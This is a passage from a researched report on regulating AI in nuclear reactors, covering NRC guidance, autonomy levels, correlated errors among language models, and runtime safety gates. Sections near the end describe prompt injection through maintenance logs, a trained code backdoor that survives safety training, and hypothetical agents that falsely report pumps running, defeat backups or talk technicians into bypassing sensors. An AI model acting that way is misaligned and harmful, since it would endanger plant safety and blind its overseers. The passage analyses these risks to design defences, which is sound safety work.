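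The institute recommended new guidance on the quality of training data, tests that cover rare events, fail-safe design, and documenting computations. Fail-safe design would include detecting inputs very different from the training data and stopping the resulting errors from spreading. Detecting such inputs is harder than checking each sensor against its usual range, because water level and coolant pressure may both look normal even when the combination does not appear in the training data.

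Testing a model on rare events is even harder. Developers usually hold back part of their data and check that the model does about as well on it as on the rest. For a reactor, nearly all the data in both parts come from normal operation, so a good score is little evidence of how the model would do in an accident. Software testers have long had the same trouble finding realistic demands, and the institute wanted AI specialists to suggest further methods.

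### Guidance instead of a new rule

An NRC working group then considered nine options for dealing with the gaps. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) presented them that September. The group preferred five kinds of guidance: a staff technical report, a research letter, interim staff guidance, a desk guide for staff, and a single regulatory guide covering all AI. Its least preferred options were revising the existing guides one by one, relying on outside AI standards, changing nothing, and starting a new rulemaking.

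The group based this preference on the AI uses it knew about and the technology's maturity in the nuclear sector. It recommended starting with specific topics, such as monitoring equipment, and choosing a suitable document for each. This is sensible if AI stays out of safety systems for some years, because anyone writing a rule now would have to guess at designs that nobody has submitted. But owners of digital systems have already had trouble working without settled expectations. At Oconee, Duke was unsure how much detail the NRC wanted. Dennis acknowledged that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers struggle to tell whether an AI application is complete.

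In October 2025 the NRC listed further work on its framework for AI among its plans for the next twelve months. Its account of its progress in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a web page it updated that November, includes a steering committee, a public workshop and a strategic plan, but no new guidance on AI in plants. (The page's title reflects an executive order of September 29, 2026, which led the NRC to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or "SI", in its communications. The agency explains that both terms refer to the same technologies.)

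The most concrete progress concerns condition monitoring, in which sensors track the health of equipment so that staff can repair it when it needs repair instead of on a fixed schedule. NRC slides from May 2026 describe a February report on how closely to examine such a program. The answer depends on four factors:

- how much the equipment matters to the plant's risk;
- whether the program only describes the equipment's condition, diagnoses faults or predicts them;
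- what would happen if the program led staff to do the wrong thing;
- whether the technology is proven or new.

Under this approach, a new predictive model for an auxiliary feedwater pump would presumably get much closer scrutiny than one for a pump that only serves the turbine. NRC staff were still developing a possible framework for the machine-learning part. To support future guidance "as needed", the NRC collected information on the industry's plans at a meeting that month (NRC, *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring*, 2026).

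### A rehearsal with a mock application

To try out what a review might involve, Argonne National Laboratory wrote a mock safety application and Sandia National Laboratories worked out how to evaluate it (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025, *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?*).

The application covered an advisory AI system that monitors equipment at an Argonne test facility for purifying liquid sodium, a coolant for some advanced reactors. A physics model, calibrated on earlier data, predicts what the sensors should read. When the readings differ, a reasoning program combines the difference with earlier estimates of how often each part fails, and ranks the likely faults. This design is much easier to explain than a large neural network, so the exercise was an easy test of the review process.

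Reviewers still wanted to know how accuracy varies with each input, what happens if a faulty sensor drops out, when staff should recalibrate the model, and how its warnings fit with maintenance procedures. They also asked how the developers chose the warning threshold and the starting estimates of how often parts fail.

The starting estimates can matter a great deal, as invented figures show. Suppose that a component has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty on a given day, and that a warning sign appears on 90 percent of faulty days and 1 percent of healthy ones. When the sign appears, the chance of a real fault is:

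(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8 percent

If the developers had started from 1 in 100 instead, the same sign would mean a 48 percent chance. A technician might keep watching at the first figure and shut the equipment down at the second, even though the sensors and the physics model are the same.

Vilim and colleagues proposed a checklist for judging whether an application is ready for review. It grades performance, robustness, transparency, security and usability on a four-level scale, where the lowest level of transparency is a "black box" model. They warned that the best-performing model might not make the safest system, because people may misread its output or trust it too much. They concluded that the accuracy an AI system needs should depend on its effect on safety, but left determining the required accuracy to future research. Without that requirement, reviewers can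 grade how thoroughly an applicant has studied a model but can't determine whether it is accurate enough.

The team expected to publish its report in early 2026 but was still presenting a draft in March, according to the agenda in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*.

### The principles shared with Britain and Canada

In September 2024 the NRC, Britain's ONR and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. Its topics include the use of existing safety and security engineering principles, human and organizational factors, AI system architecture, managing AI systems throughout their life, and documenting their safety and security.

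The paper sets no limits or tests, and the three regulators expected each country to do its own analysis of new technologies, so they could apply the same existing principles and reach different results. If ONR applies its limit on software reliability claims and its preference for non-computer backups to AI, a British plant would need a simple second system no matter how well a learned model performed. The NRC could accept a digital backup or an operator instead.

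The NRC is also working with regulators in France and Germany on software that analyzes text. The NRC's part of the project sorts reports of plant events, and experts still make the judgments. This could improve on the keyword searches that Liu and Ma used to find digital failures.

### Levels of autonomy

The NRC proposed a scale of autonomy in its 2023 strategic plan for AI. The agency calls the levels "notional" and treats them as a starting point for discussion.

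| Level | Role of AI | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Do everything |
| 1, insight | Helps with optimization, guidance or business processes that do not affect the plant's safety, security or control | Decide, with help |
| 2, collaboration | Makes recommendations that could affect safety, security or control | Check each recommendation and carry it out |
| 3, operation | Makes decisions and acts on them | Supervise |
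| 4, fully autonomous | Operates, controls and adapts | No role that the system relies on |

Paperwork normally belongs at level 1, advice on important equipment at level 2, and control at level 3 or 4. The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is weak because it depends on whether the person really checks the AI's advice. If an AI system recommends isolating a steam generator and gives the operator 30 seconds to agree, the operator formally makes the decision but only has time to accept or refuse. NRC reviewers already deal with this problem when a plant owner relies on operators as a backup.

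The scale also leaves out how the AI works and how bad a failure would be. A simple learned model that adjusts a ventilation fan by itself could rank higher than a language model whose advice guides operators during an accident, even though the advice might be more dangerous.

The NRC's first project plan included a task to decide how much scrutiny each level needs, along with rules for staffing and remote operation. A contractor was due to deliver a draft by mid-2026 and a final report by the end of that year. The agency set no date for any resulting guidance or rules, and warned that they might not be ready by the end of fiscal 2027. It has since revised the plan, so these dates may have moved.

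### The microreactor proposal

The NRC's most important proposal on autonomy so far concerns very small reactors, which their developers hope to build in large numbers and place in remote areas. On May 1, 2026, the NRC published *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*, a set of proposed rules called Part 57. According to the NRC's summary, the rules would provide for design features and programs that allow reactors to run from off site or without operators, and would adjust staffing requirements. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a fleet of reactors.

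Reactors would qualify based on how they behave in an accident, and their power would have no fixed limit. According to NRC slides, a design must be able to prevent accidents or limit their effects without active systems or operator action. After a broad range of accidents, the dose in areas open to the public must not exceed 1 rem, a little more than the average American receives from all sources in a year and a half.

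This approach reduces how much anyone has to trust the controller. If the reactor stays safe when nobody does anything, it also stays safe when the control software freezes or loses its connection. The harder case is software that does something wrong, such as pulling out control rods at the wrong time. Designers would have to show that the physics of the core, or a rod limit the controller cannot override, keeps that mistake harmless too. Autonomous operation also does not require AI, because an ordinary program can hold a reactor at steady power.

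The details are not settled. The NRC invited comments on remote and autonomous operation until June 15, according to *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. The microreactor rule was presumably still a proposal at the end of October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalized under Executive Order 14300.

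### Paperwork and advice in today's plants

The most widespread use of AI in American nuclear plants is searching documents. In November 2024, Atomic Canyon announced that it had installed its software at Diablo Canyon, reportedly the first generative AI system on site at an American nuclear plant. In August 2026, the company launched an assistant for the whole fleet, developed with EPRI, the Nuclear Energy Institute and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

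World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes an assistant that answers questions using NRC guides and industry standards, and finds records of past events by meaning as well as by keyword. Its search models were trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC data. Constellation, which runs 21 reactors, was among those that tried the assistant during a six-month pilot. The launch made it available to plants that belong to the sponsoring organizations, but availability does not show how many plants use it or how often.

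A search tool that cannot start a pump or trip a reactor can still mislead its user, for example by missing the one event report that describes the fault they are dealing with. The company was also developing a troubleshooting assistant, with a pilot due by the end of 2026. If the assistant suggested what was wrong with important equipment, it would be giving advice in the NRC's sense, even though it might look to the user like the same search box.

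AI can also affect safety through paperwork. At an NRC workshop in September 2025, a speaker from the company Nuclearn described how AI was changing the documents that plants prepare for 50.59 changes. If a language model drafts a convincing but wrong answer to one of the eight questions and a busy engineer signs it, the owner may make the change without the NRC review that could have caught the mistake. The owner remains responsible for the answer.

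Other talks on the NRC's agendas covered a search tool at the reactor developer TerraPower, plant license renewals at Duke, and Westinghouse software that plans the arrangement of fuel in the core and helps with visual inspections of parts. NRC staff also use AI. They identified 61 possible uses within the agency and judged 36 suitable for current AI tools. A 2025 talk described using AI in reviews of requests to raise a plant's power. None of the agendas lists a learned model operating in the protection system of an American power reactor.

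### What happened at Purdue

Digital control has gone furthest at Purdue's research reactor, PUR-1, which makes no electricity. The reactor dates from 1962 and produces about as much power as ten microwave ovens use, according to Purdue University's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026). A large power reactor gives off roughly 300,000 times as much heat. Purdue replaced PUR-1's analog controls with digital ones in 2019, and calls it the only all-digital reactor that the NRC has licensed. That may be true if "all-digital" means that every part of the instrumentation and control is digital. But the university also says that digital equipment elsewhere in the country is mostly limited to sensors, which overlooks the digital protection systems at Oconee and Vogtle.

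In July 2026 Idaho National Laboratory, which was behind the test, announced that researchers had adjusted PUR-1's power remotely and automatically, without anyone at Purdue moving a rod by hand. *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a system that linked the reactor in Indiana, a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia, and computers in Idaho that calculated the instructions. The instructions moved one auxiliary control rod to smooth out small fluctuations and hold the power steady.

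The researchers automated this job in two stages. They first used a digital control loop, which repeatedly measures the power, compares it with a target and calculates a correction. Engineers have used such loops for decades, including in the turbine and feedwater controls of power plants, so the new element at this stage was the distance. The researchers then added a reinforcement learning model, which learns by trial and error which actions bring the best results, and ran it in software that simulates the physics of the reactor. This model was part of the control loop, but it was not a language model and had one narrow task.

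Chris Ritter of Idaho National Laboratory said that "the reactor's own safety controls always have the final say in this experiment". This arrangement follows defense in depth, with AI in the ordinary control layer and a separate layer ready to shut the reactor down. The test therefore gives no evidence on whether a learned model could serve in the protection system.

Neither the laboratory nor Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) reports how long the test ran, how far the rod could move, whether the safety systems ever had to act, or whether the learned model did better than the ordinary loop. Without these details, it is hard to judge how much the test shows. For example, if the rod could change the power only slightly, even a very bad controller would have done little harm.

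The test relied on a digital twin, a computer model that stays synchronized with the real reactor and exchanges data with it in both directions. Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, distinguish it from two simpler arrangements: a digital model, which changes only when somebody updates it, and a digital shadow, which receives data from the reactor but sends nothing back. Digital shadows are typical of plants that isolate their networks against cyberattack.

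The direction of that data distinguishes advice from control better than the software's description does. A shadow can only inform people, however capable its AI is, because it has no path to the equipment, whereas the same AI in a twin can move a control rod. British regulators relied on this distinction when they made the EPR's designers restrict its protection system to one-way communication.

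Theos and colleagues ran their digital twin alongside the reactor through complete operating cycles to estimate the reactor's condition, detect anomalies and make short-term forecasts. They present this work as preparation for autonomous control. They require a nuclear twin to be more than 90 percent accurate, which may be enough for a forecast that a person will check. This accuracy measures how closely predictions match the reactor, so it cannot replace the failure probability per demand that a protection system needs. They also call for an "agentic AI-driven" interface to help people use the twin. This would bring an AI agent close to a reactor's controls, though its role would be to present information.

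In slides from March 2026, PUR-1's associate director, Chatzidakis (2026), described a project to validate semi-autonomous control in further experiments planned at the reactor. The project's partners include the University of New Mexico and Argonne.

### Microsoft and the Energy Department

Microsoft, whose cloud service carried part of the Purdue test, has also committed $60 million to a partnership with the Department of Energy under the Genesis Mission, the department's program for using AI in science and energy. Larson (2026) reports in *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* that the partnership's aims include automating reactor control and reducing licensing paperwork at the national laboratories.

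Using AI to draft licensing documents requires very different evidence from using it to control a reactor. A company can show within months that a drafting tool is useful, because reviewers will find many of its errors and the time it saves is easy to measure. A controller has to behave well in conditions that almost never occur, so success with documents would be little evidence that the same company's software could safely control a reactor.

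The Department of Energy can authorize its own reactors, so AI control of reactors could advance at its laboratories before the NRC has guidance for it. A rule the NRC finalized in October lets commercial license applicants use test data from the department's reactor demonstrations, though the NRC still judges safety independently. If one of those demonstrations used AI for control, an application that relied on its data could give NRC reviewers their first real case of AI control.

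## Does the common-cause argument apply to AI agents?

An AI agent is a system built on a learned model, usually a language model, that chooses actions and carries them out with tools, such as a program that opens a valve. The NRC's case for diverse backups rests on three claims about ordinary software: every copy of a program has the same flaws, separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and no practical amount of testing can show that the remaining flaws are rare enough to ignore. Most of this reasoning also applies to agents, and agents pose additional dangers that nuclear regulators did not have to consider.

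### Copies of one model

A model's behavior comes from its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Four copies of a model have identical weights, so they share any gap that training left. But language models usually choose each word partly at random, so copies may answer the same question differently, and one might avoid a mistake that the others make.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures how much this randomness helps when teams of small models make rough numerical estimates. Two team members' deviations from the average error on each question were almost uncorrelated (between −0.01 and 0.03). Adding copies therefore averages out the random part of the error but does not reduce the average error, which all the copies share. If an agent tends to mistake a slowly falling water level for a faulty gauge, four copies will mostly make the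 same mistake.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

An owner could instead use models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly picked the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 percent. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance.

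Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Chance is a slightly unfair baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But why two models make the same mistake hardly matters for safety, because neither can then correct the other.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups.

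Researchers had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen grader marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher, 51 percent to 41, on a multiple-choice version with known answers. An agent that supervises another agent may therefore approve errors it would have made itself.

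These studies used multiple-choice tests and models that are now old, but researchers in 2026 have looked at programs and open-ended answers. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-launch experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test.

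Of those 48 programs, 27 never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 of the million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was drawing the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs from several companies' tools and in all three languages.

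Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. The other 5,452 trios failed about 416 times each on average, and none failed more than 419 times. Voting removed nearly all the failures caused by individual mistakes, but almost none of those caused by the mistake the programs shared.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems. After programs that failed a basic check were discarded, a single program was on average 88 percent reliable. Voting among five raised this to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, the share was only 24 percent. Varying the prompts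 hardly helped. Failures also overlapped more on inputs at the edge of the permitted range, which is a bad sign for safety systems because they have to work in unusual conditions.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports the largest comparison. All 67 models, from 21 providers, gave a wrong answer to 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. Chen calculated an expected rate of 2.3 percent from how often each pair of models failed together, so comparing models two at a time understates how often all of them fail at once. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the 17, since a wrong key would make every model appear to fail.

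The question format also affected how often all the models failed together. Chen gave a set of models 79 graduate-level science questions. Almost no question was missed by every model in multiple-choice form, but all of them got the same ten wrong when they had to write their own answers. An agent in a plant has to decide for itself what to do, which is closer to writing an answer than to choosing one from a list.

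Diversity does help when the models are about equally good. In one of Chen's tests, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three runs of the best model by 2.7 percentage points on average. If some models are much weaker, they can outvote the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84 percent while the best single model scored 91 percent, even though 98 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

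AI models may make more similar errors than people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that companies train their models on much of the same public material, so a plant owner can't establish independence by buying agents from two suppliers. The National Research Council rejected this kind of "nameplate" diversity in 1997, and the problem is probably worse for language models than it was for processors.

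Ghanem would measure independence for each pair of models. A tester gives the checking model some flaws from an unrelated source and some that the other model produced. If the checking model misses 10 percent of the unrelated flaws and 40 percent of the other model's, the ratio is 4. A ratio of 1 would mean independence. The result applies only to those versions of the two models, so the owner has to repeat the test after an update.

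### Four agents, each wrong 1 percent of the time

Suppose four agents watch the same plant, and each of them wrongly does nothing in 1 percent of emergencies. Any two votes start the cooling pumps, so the system fails when three or four agents are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of failure in an emergency is 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴, or about 4 in a million.

Now suppose that half of each agent's errors come from situations that defeat all four. Chen gives a formula for errors of this kind. In a fraction *s* of emergencies every agent fails, and in the rest each agent fails independently with probability *e*:

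error rate of one agent = s + (1 − s) × e

If the chance *s* that a shared error makes all four agents wrong is 0.005, then the chance *e* that each agent is wrong independently must also be about 0.005 for each to be wrong 1 percent of the time. The chance that at least three are wrong is then 0.005 + 0.995 × (4e³(1 − e) + e⁴), or about 0.0050005.

| | At least three agents wrong | All four wrong |
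|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 4 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| Half the errors shared | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

If the agents share half their errors, the system is about 1,260 times more likely to fail than if their errors were independent. As with sensor channels, adding more agents would not help, and testing them one at a time would not reveal that they share errors. Adding a simple level switch that fails once in 1,000 demands, for unrelated reasons, would reduce the chance of total failure to 1 in 200,000.

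Half is a plausible share of errors for the agents to have in common, and it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between any two agents' errors. Chen measured correlations of 0.53 between different models on mathematics, 0.27 on programming, and 0.80 between repeated runs of a single model in another test. The example is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that every shared error affects all four agents, when in practice some may affect only two or three.

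An error rate of 1 in 200 is high enough to measure, and about 600 realistic tests without a failure would rule it out. Testers can therefore find out that an agent is not good enough, which they often can't do with well-made safety software. But showing that an agent is as reliable as a protection system is still as hard as it is for ordinary software.

### Teams that check less

Agents can also fail together because each leaves the checking to others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Anthropic model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. The goals were incompatible, so the experiment showed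 which one the agents gave up.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. An owner could not have predicted the team's behavior by testing one agent or by testing the team on a different task.

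The researchers had another model read the transcripts. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, or to fix the problem when they did notice. These differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less of the gap in the news task.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification, plus one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any part of it.

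The study covers only Claude models and only office and programming work. It also treats the single agent's choice as correct, which is debatable when the goals conflict. But if agents running a plant behaved like this, giving each one a different model might not help, because the problem comes from how the team divides its work. People do this too, as at Turkey Point, where two pumps stayed disabled through a shift change because operators thought the alarms were part of a test.

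### How agents differ from ordinary software

An agent usually has no complete specification. Engineers could inspect Darlington's shutdown software because tables stated exactly what it should do, but nobody can write such tables for an agent that must keep a plant cool and deal with whatever comes up. Ghanem notes that checking a system against its specification can't catch errors in the specification itself. This strengthens the case for a backup, as long as the backup has a narrower job that can be completely specified, such as starting the pumps when the level falls to 11.5 percent.

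An agent's behavior also varies between runs, which slightly weakens the common-cause argument because copies do not always fail at the same time. The sequencers at Turkey Point had some similar protection because they were out of step. But only part of an agent's error is random, and the randomness makes failures harder to reproduce and investigate. Developers can remove most of the randomness, which would bring the agent closer to the deterministic behavior the NRC expects, but the copies would then make the same mistakes at the same time.

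Developers also update models often. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) treats the model as a controller whose owner replaces it every few months. By the earlier calculation, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about seven months of tests on one rig, so a model could be obsolete before its tests were finished. An update that reaches every copy on the same day can also introduce a new flaw in all of them. Both problems strengthen the case for a backup. An owner can avoid most of the problem by freezing one version, as the Canadian regulator required at Darlington, but then gives up later corrections.

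An outsider can manipulate an agent through what it reads. Language models receive instructions and data as the same kind of text, so a sentence in a maintenance log may work as a command. The failure probabilities in this field assume that the plant's demands arise by chance, but an attacker looks for an input that works and gives it to every copy of the agent. Ghanem lists attacks that transfer between related models among the drawbacks of shared ancestry. This difference strengthens the case more than any other. It also affects the choice of backup, because a float switch that responds only to the water level can't follow written instructions.

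Finally, an agent might pursue goals that its developers did not intend, though the evidence for this is thinner. Ghanem cites an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a model to insert security flaws into code when it saw a certain trigger, and found that the habit survived later safety training. Because they trained the habit deliberately, the experiment does not show how often one arises by itself. The possibility still strengthens the case for a backup. Unlike a programming error, an agent with an unintended goal might try to defeat the backup, for example by raising an alarm limit or persuading a technician to bypass a sensor. The backup must therefore be out of the agent's reach as well as different from it.

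### An agent in charge of cooling

The four points that the NRC's commissioners set in 1993 can apply to an AI agent without rewording. Suppose the owner of the imaginary plant in the earlier loss-of-feedwater example puts an agent in charge of the water supply to the steam generators. Four copies of the agent, in separate cabinets, read the maintenance log as well as the water level, flow and pressure. They adjust the feedwater valves in normal operation, and any two of them can start the auxiliary pumps. The reactor trip remains on a separate system.

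Under the first point, the owner must assess the plant's defense in depth. An agent's block, the part whose failure will not spread to other equipment, includes everything its tools can change. If the agent can change alarm settings, edit the log and send messages to the crew, its failure can corrupt the alarms and the log and mislead the crew about the state of the plant. The owner has to remove those tools or count everything they can affect as part of the failure.

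Under the second point, the analyst assumes the most harmful credible output. An ordinary pump controller can do little worse than leave the pumps off or start them needlessly, but an agent can issue any commands its tools allow, in any order, along with any text. In a loss of feedwater, a credible worst case is that the pumps stay off while the agent reports they are running. The analyst must also consider harmful actions at other times, such as flooding the steam generators with cold water.

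For the third point, the owner needs a diverse way to start the pumps. A second agent from another company would be a poor choice, because the studies of shared errors make it hard to argue that the two agents are unlikely to fail together.

The owner might rely on the operators instead. In the earlier example, the steam generators took 30 minutes to boil dry, and crews started the pumps within 8. Those crews were watching the water level themselves. A crew that has left the job to an agent for a year may be slower, and a false report from the agent could delay the crew's response further. Simulator trials would have to include an agent that wrongly reports that all is well.

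If a risk-informed application assumes that feedwater fails once in ten years, that operators fail to start the pumps 1 time in 100, and that the agent is certain to fail, the yearly chance of core damage is 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. That is 1,000 times the NRC's threshold. A relay with its own level sensors could also start the pumps when the water level falls to 11.5 percent. If the relay fails once in 10,000 demands and its failures are unrelated to the operators', the yearly chance falls to 1 in 10 million, a tenth of the threshold.

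The fourth point is the easiest to meet. The control room needs a water-level gauge and a pump switch that do not depend on the agent.

With the relay, the gauge and the switch, the plant could plausibly pass the assessment. The agent's skill would not count, because the analysis assumes that the agent has failed. A new version of the model would therefore leave the conclusion unchanged, as long as its tools and the equipment around it stayed the same. The owner might still get steadier operation and fewer needless shutdowns from the agent.

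But the four points don't cover everything an agent could do. The NRC's method lets the analyst assume that all unaffected equipment works, which is fair for a programming error. But someone who had taken control of the agent could use it to weaken the backup and then cause the upset months later. The method also starts from accidents, so it would not cover an agent that wore out the pumps over several months through bad but permitted operation.

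### Letting the model propose and simple logic decide

The relay in this example acts only after the agent has failed. Another design checks each action before it takes effect. Engineers often build it on the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module switches control from an advanced but unverified controller to a simpler, verified one when the system nears the limit of safe operation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority.

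At the imaginary plant, it might work like this:

1. The agent proposes to cut the flow to one steam generator by 10 percent.
2. A short program checks the proposal against fixed limits on the flow, the water level and the speed of the change.
3. A physics model calculates where the water level will be in ten minutes.
4. If the proposal passes both checks, the valve moves. If not, an ordinary controller takes over and holds the level steady.
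5. The monitor keeps watching the plant between proposals and switches to the ordinary controller if the level drifts too far.

In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) propose the same division for reactors. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks them against hard limits, and a validated physics calculation makes the final decision. Their company, MSBAI, built the GURU system for engineering simulations, space tracking and other uses. The reactor application is so far a research direction, consisting of a computer model of a small transportable reactor, tests against published physics benchmarks, and a prototype anomaly detector.

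One experiment by Grosvenor and colleagues unintentionally shows why the limits have to be hard. In a simulation of aircraft teams, the controller weighed keeping the aircraft apart against other objectives. A further round of training raised the share of successful missions from 56 to 70 percent, but also raised the share of runs with a collision from 2.1 to 3.9 percent. They say separation should become a fixed constraint with an independent check.

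The claim that nuclear, aviation and security guidance "now requires this pattern" is overstated. The nuclear sources cited for it are a study of gaps in the NRC's guidance and a proposed rule, neither of which is a requirement.

A simple gate is attractive partly because it changes much less often than the model behind it. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) explains that the safety case is supposed to depend on the gate alone, so that the owner can replace the model without redoing it. The paper warns that one widely used way of certifying gates does not meet this condition.

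Baheri and Wei built such a gate for language-model agents that use software tools. It uses logs of past behavior to estimate how likely a task is to end in an unsafe condition, adds a margin for uncertainty, and keeps the agent within a risk limit. No unsafe outcome occurred in 1,050 test runs with seven different controllers. By the formula for software tests, those runs alone rule out only a failure rate above about 1 in 350. The mathematics gives stronger assurance, but only if someone has correctly defined the unsafe conditions and the possible results of each action.

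A person can also understand a small gate. Bloomfield (2026) argues in *Understanding* that the purpose of a safety case is to produce such understanding. Those who approve a system must grasp its risks well enough to accept responsibility, a requirement Bloomfield derives from a principle of British nuclear regulation. Automation can undermine this understanding by producing documents that look coherent although nobody fully understands the system they describe. Bloomfield proposes that each participant in a decision write down what they personally understand, so that others can challenge it. The proposal is still at an early stage, but it suggests that engineers should be able to explain every rule in the gate, and that asking a language model to write the gate's safety case could defeat the purpose.

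### What a gate cannot catch

A gate that checks an agent's actions can be wrong for the same reason as the agent. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a safety filter that uses the same corrupted sensor data as the planner can reproduce a common-cause failure. If a stuck gauge wrongly shows that a steam generator is full, the agent will propose sending it less water and the gate will approve. The gate needs its own sensors, preferably ones that measure a different quantity, such as the pressure of the reactor's cooling water.

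The gate also enforces only the limits that somebody wrote down. A missing rule, a wrong threshold or a physics model used outside the conditions it was validated for will let a dangerous action through. The logic at Turkey Point was simple compared with any AI model, but a mistake in it still got past an independent reviewer and several full tests. A sequence of permitted steps can also cause harm together unless the gate tracks their combined effect.

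A gate that only screens an agent's proposed actions fails when the agent does nothing. In a loss of feedwater, for example, the danger is that nobody starts the pumps. The monitor has to act on its own, based on the state of the plant, and soon enough to help. It also needs a safe state to move the system to. A reactor can shut down and rely on its auxiliary pumps, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent.

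Some of what an agent does never reaches the gate. If it advises a technician to bypass a level channel for testing, and the technician does so by hand, there is no unsafe command for an automatic check to block. The owner could limit the agent's messages or require a second source before anyone acts on them, but this would make the agent less useful.

How often a gate fails depends on how often the agent proposes unsafe actions. Suppose a gate lets through 1 unsafe action in 10,000. It will fail about once in 10,000 years if the agent proposes one unsafe action a year, but about once in 27 years if the agent proposes one a day. An owner who replaces the model therefore has to check how often the new one makes unsafe proposals, even if the gate has not changed. If an attacker is choosing the proposals, the 1 in 10,000 rate no longer applies, because the attacker will search for actions that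 the gate lets through.

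## What do advocates and critics of nuclear-style rules for AI argue?

Anyone who builds a gate or a backup for an AI agent has to convince somebody that it is good enough. For a reactor, a government agency makes that judgment and can refuse approval. Several people have proposed similar reviews for AI, mostly for the most powerful models and not for agents that run machinery. Others cite nuclear regulation as an example to avoid. Both sides tend to treat nuclear regulation as a whole, but the history of digital safety systems allows some of its parts to be judged separately, including the diverse backup, the reviewers' independence and the length of the reviews.

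### The case for copying nuclear regulation

Khlaaf's (2023) Time article, *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, opens by criticizing prominent AI researchers for repeatedly comparing their technology to nuclear weapons and warning of human extinction. Khlaaf thought the warning rested on a "hypothetical and unproven" risk that the language models of the time would soon lead to artificial general intelligence. The title compares AI to nuclear energy instead. Reactor regulation doesn't depend on such a forecast, because it deals with known machines, which owners must show are safe before running them.

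In October 2026 a former safety lead at OpenAI also called for rules like those for nuclear plants. Releases of frontier models, the most capable ones, should have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", according to Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. Nuclear experience only partly supports this. Redundancy would add little if every safety check used the same model, so a laboratory would need checks that work in different ways. The time a review takes is also justified only if the reviewers find something.

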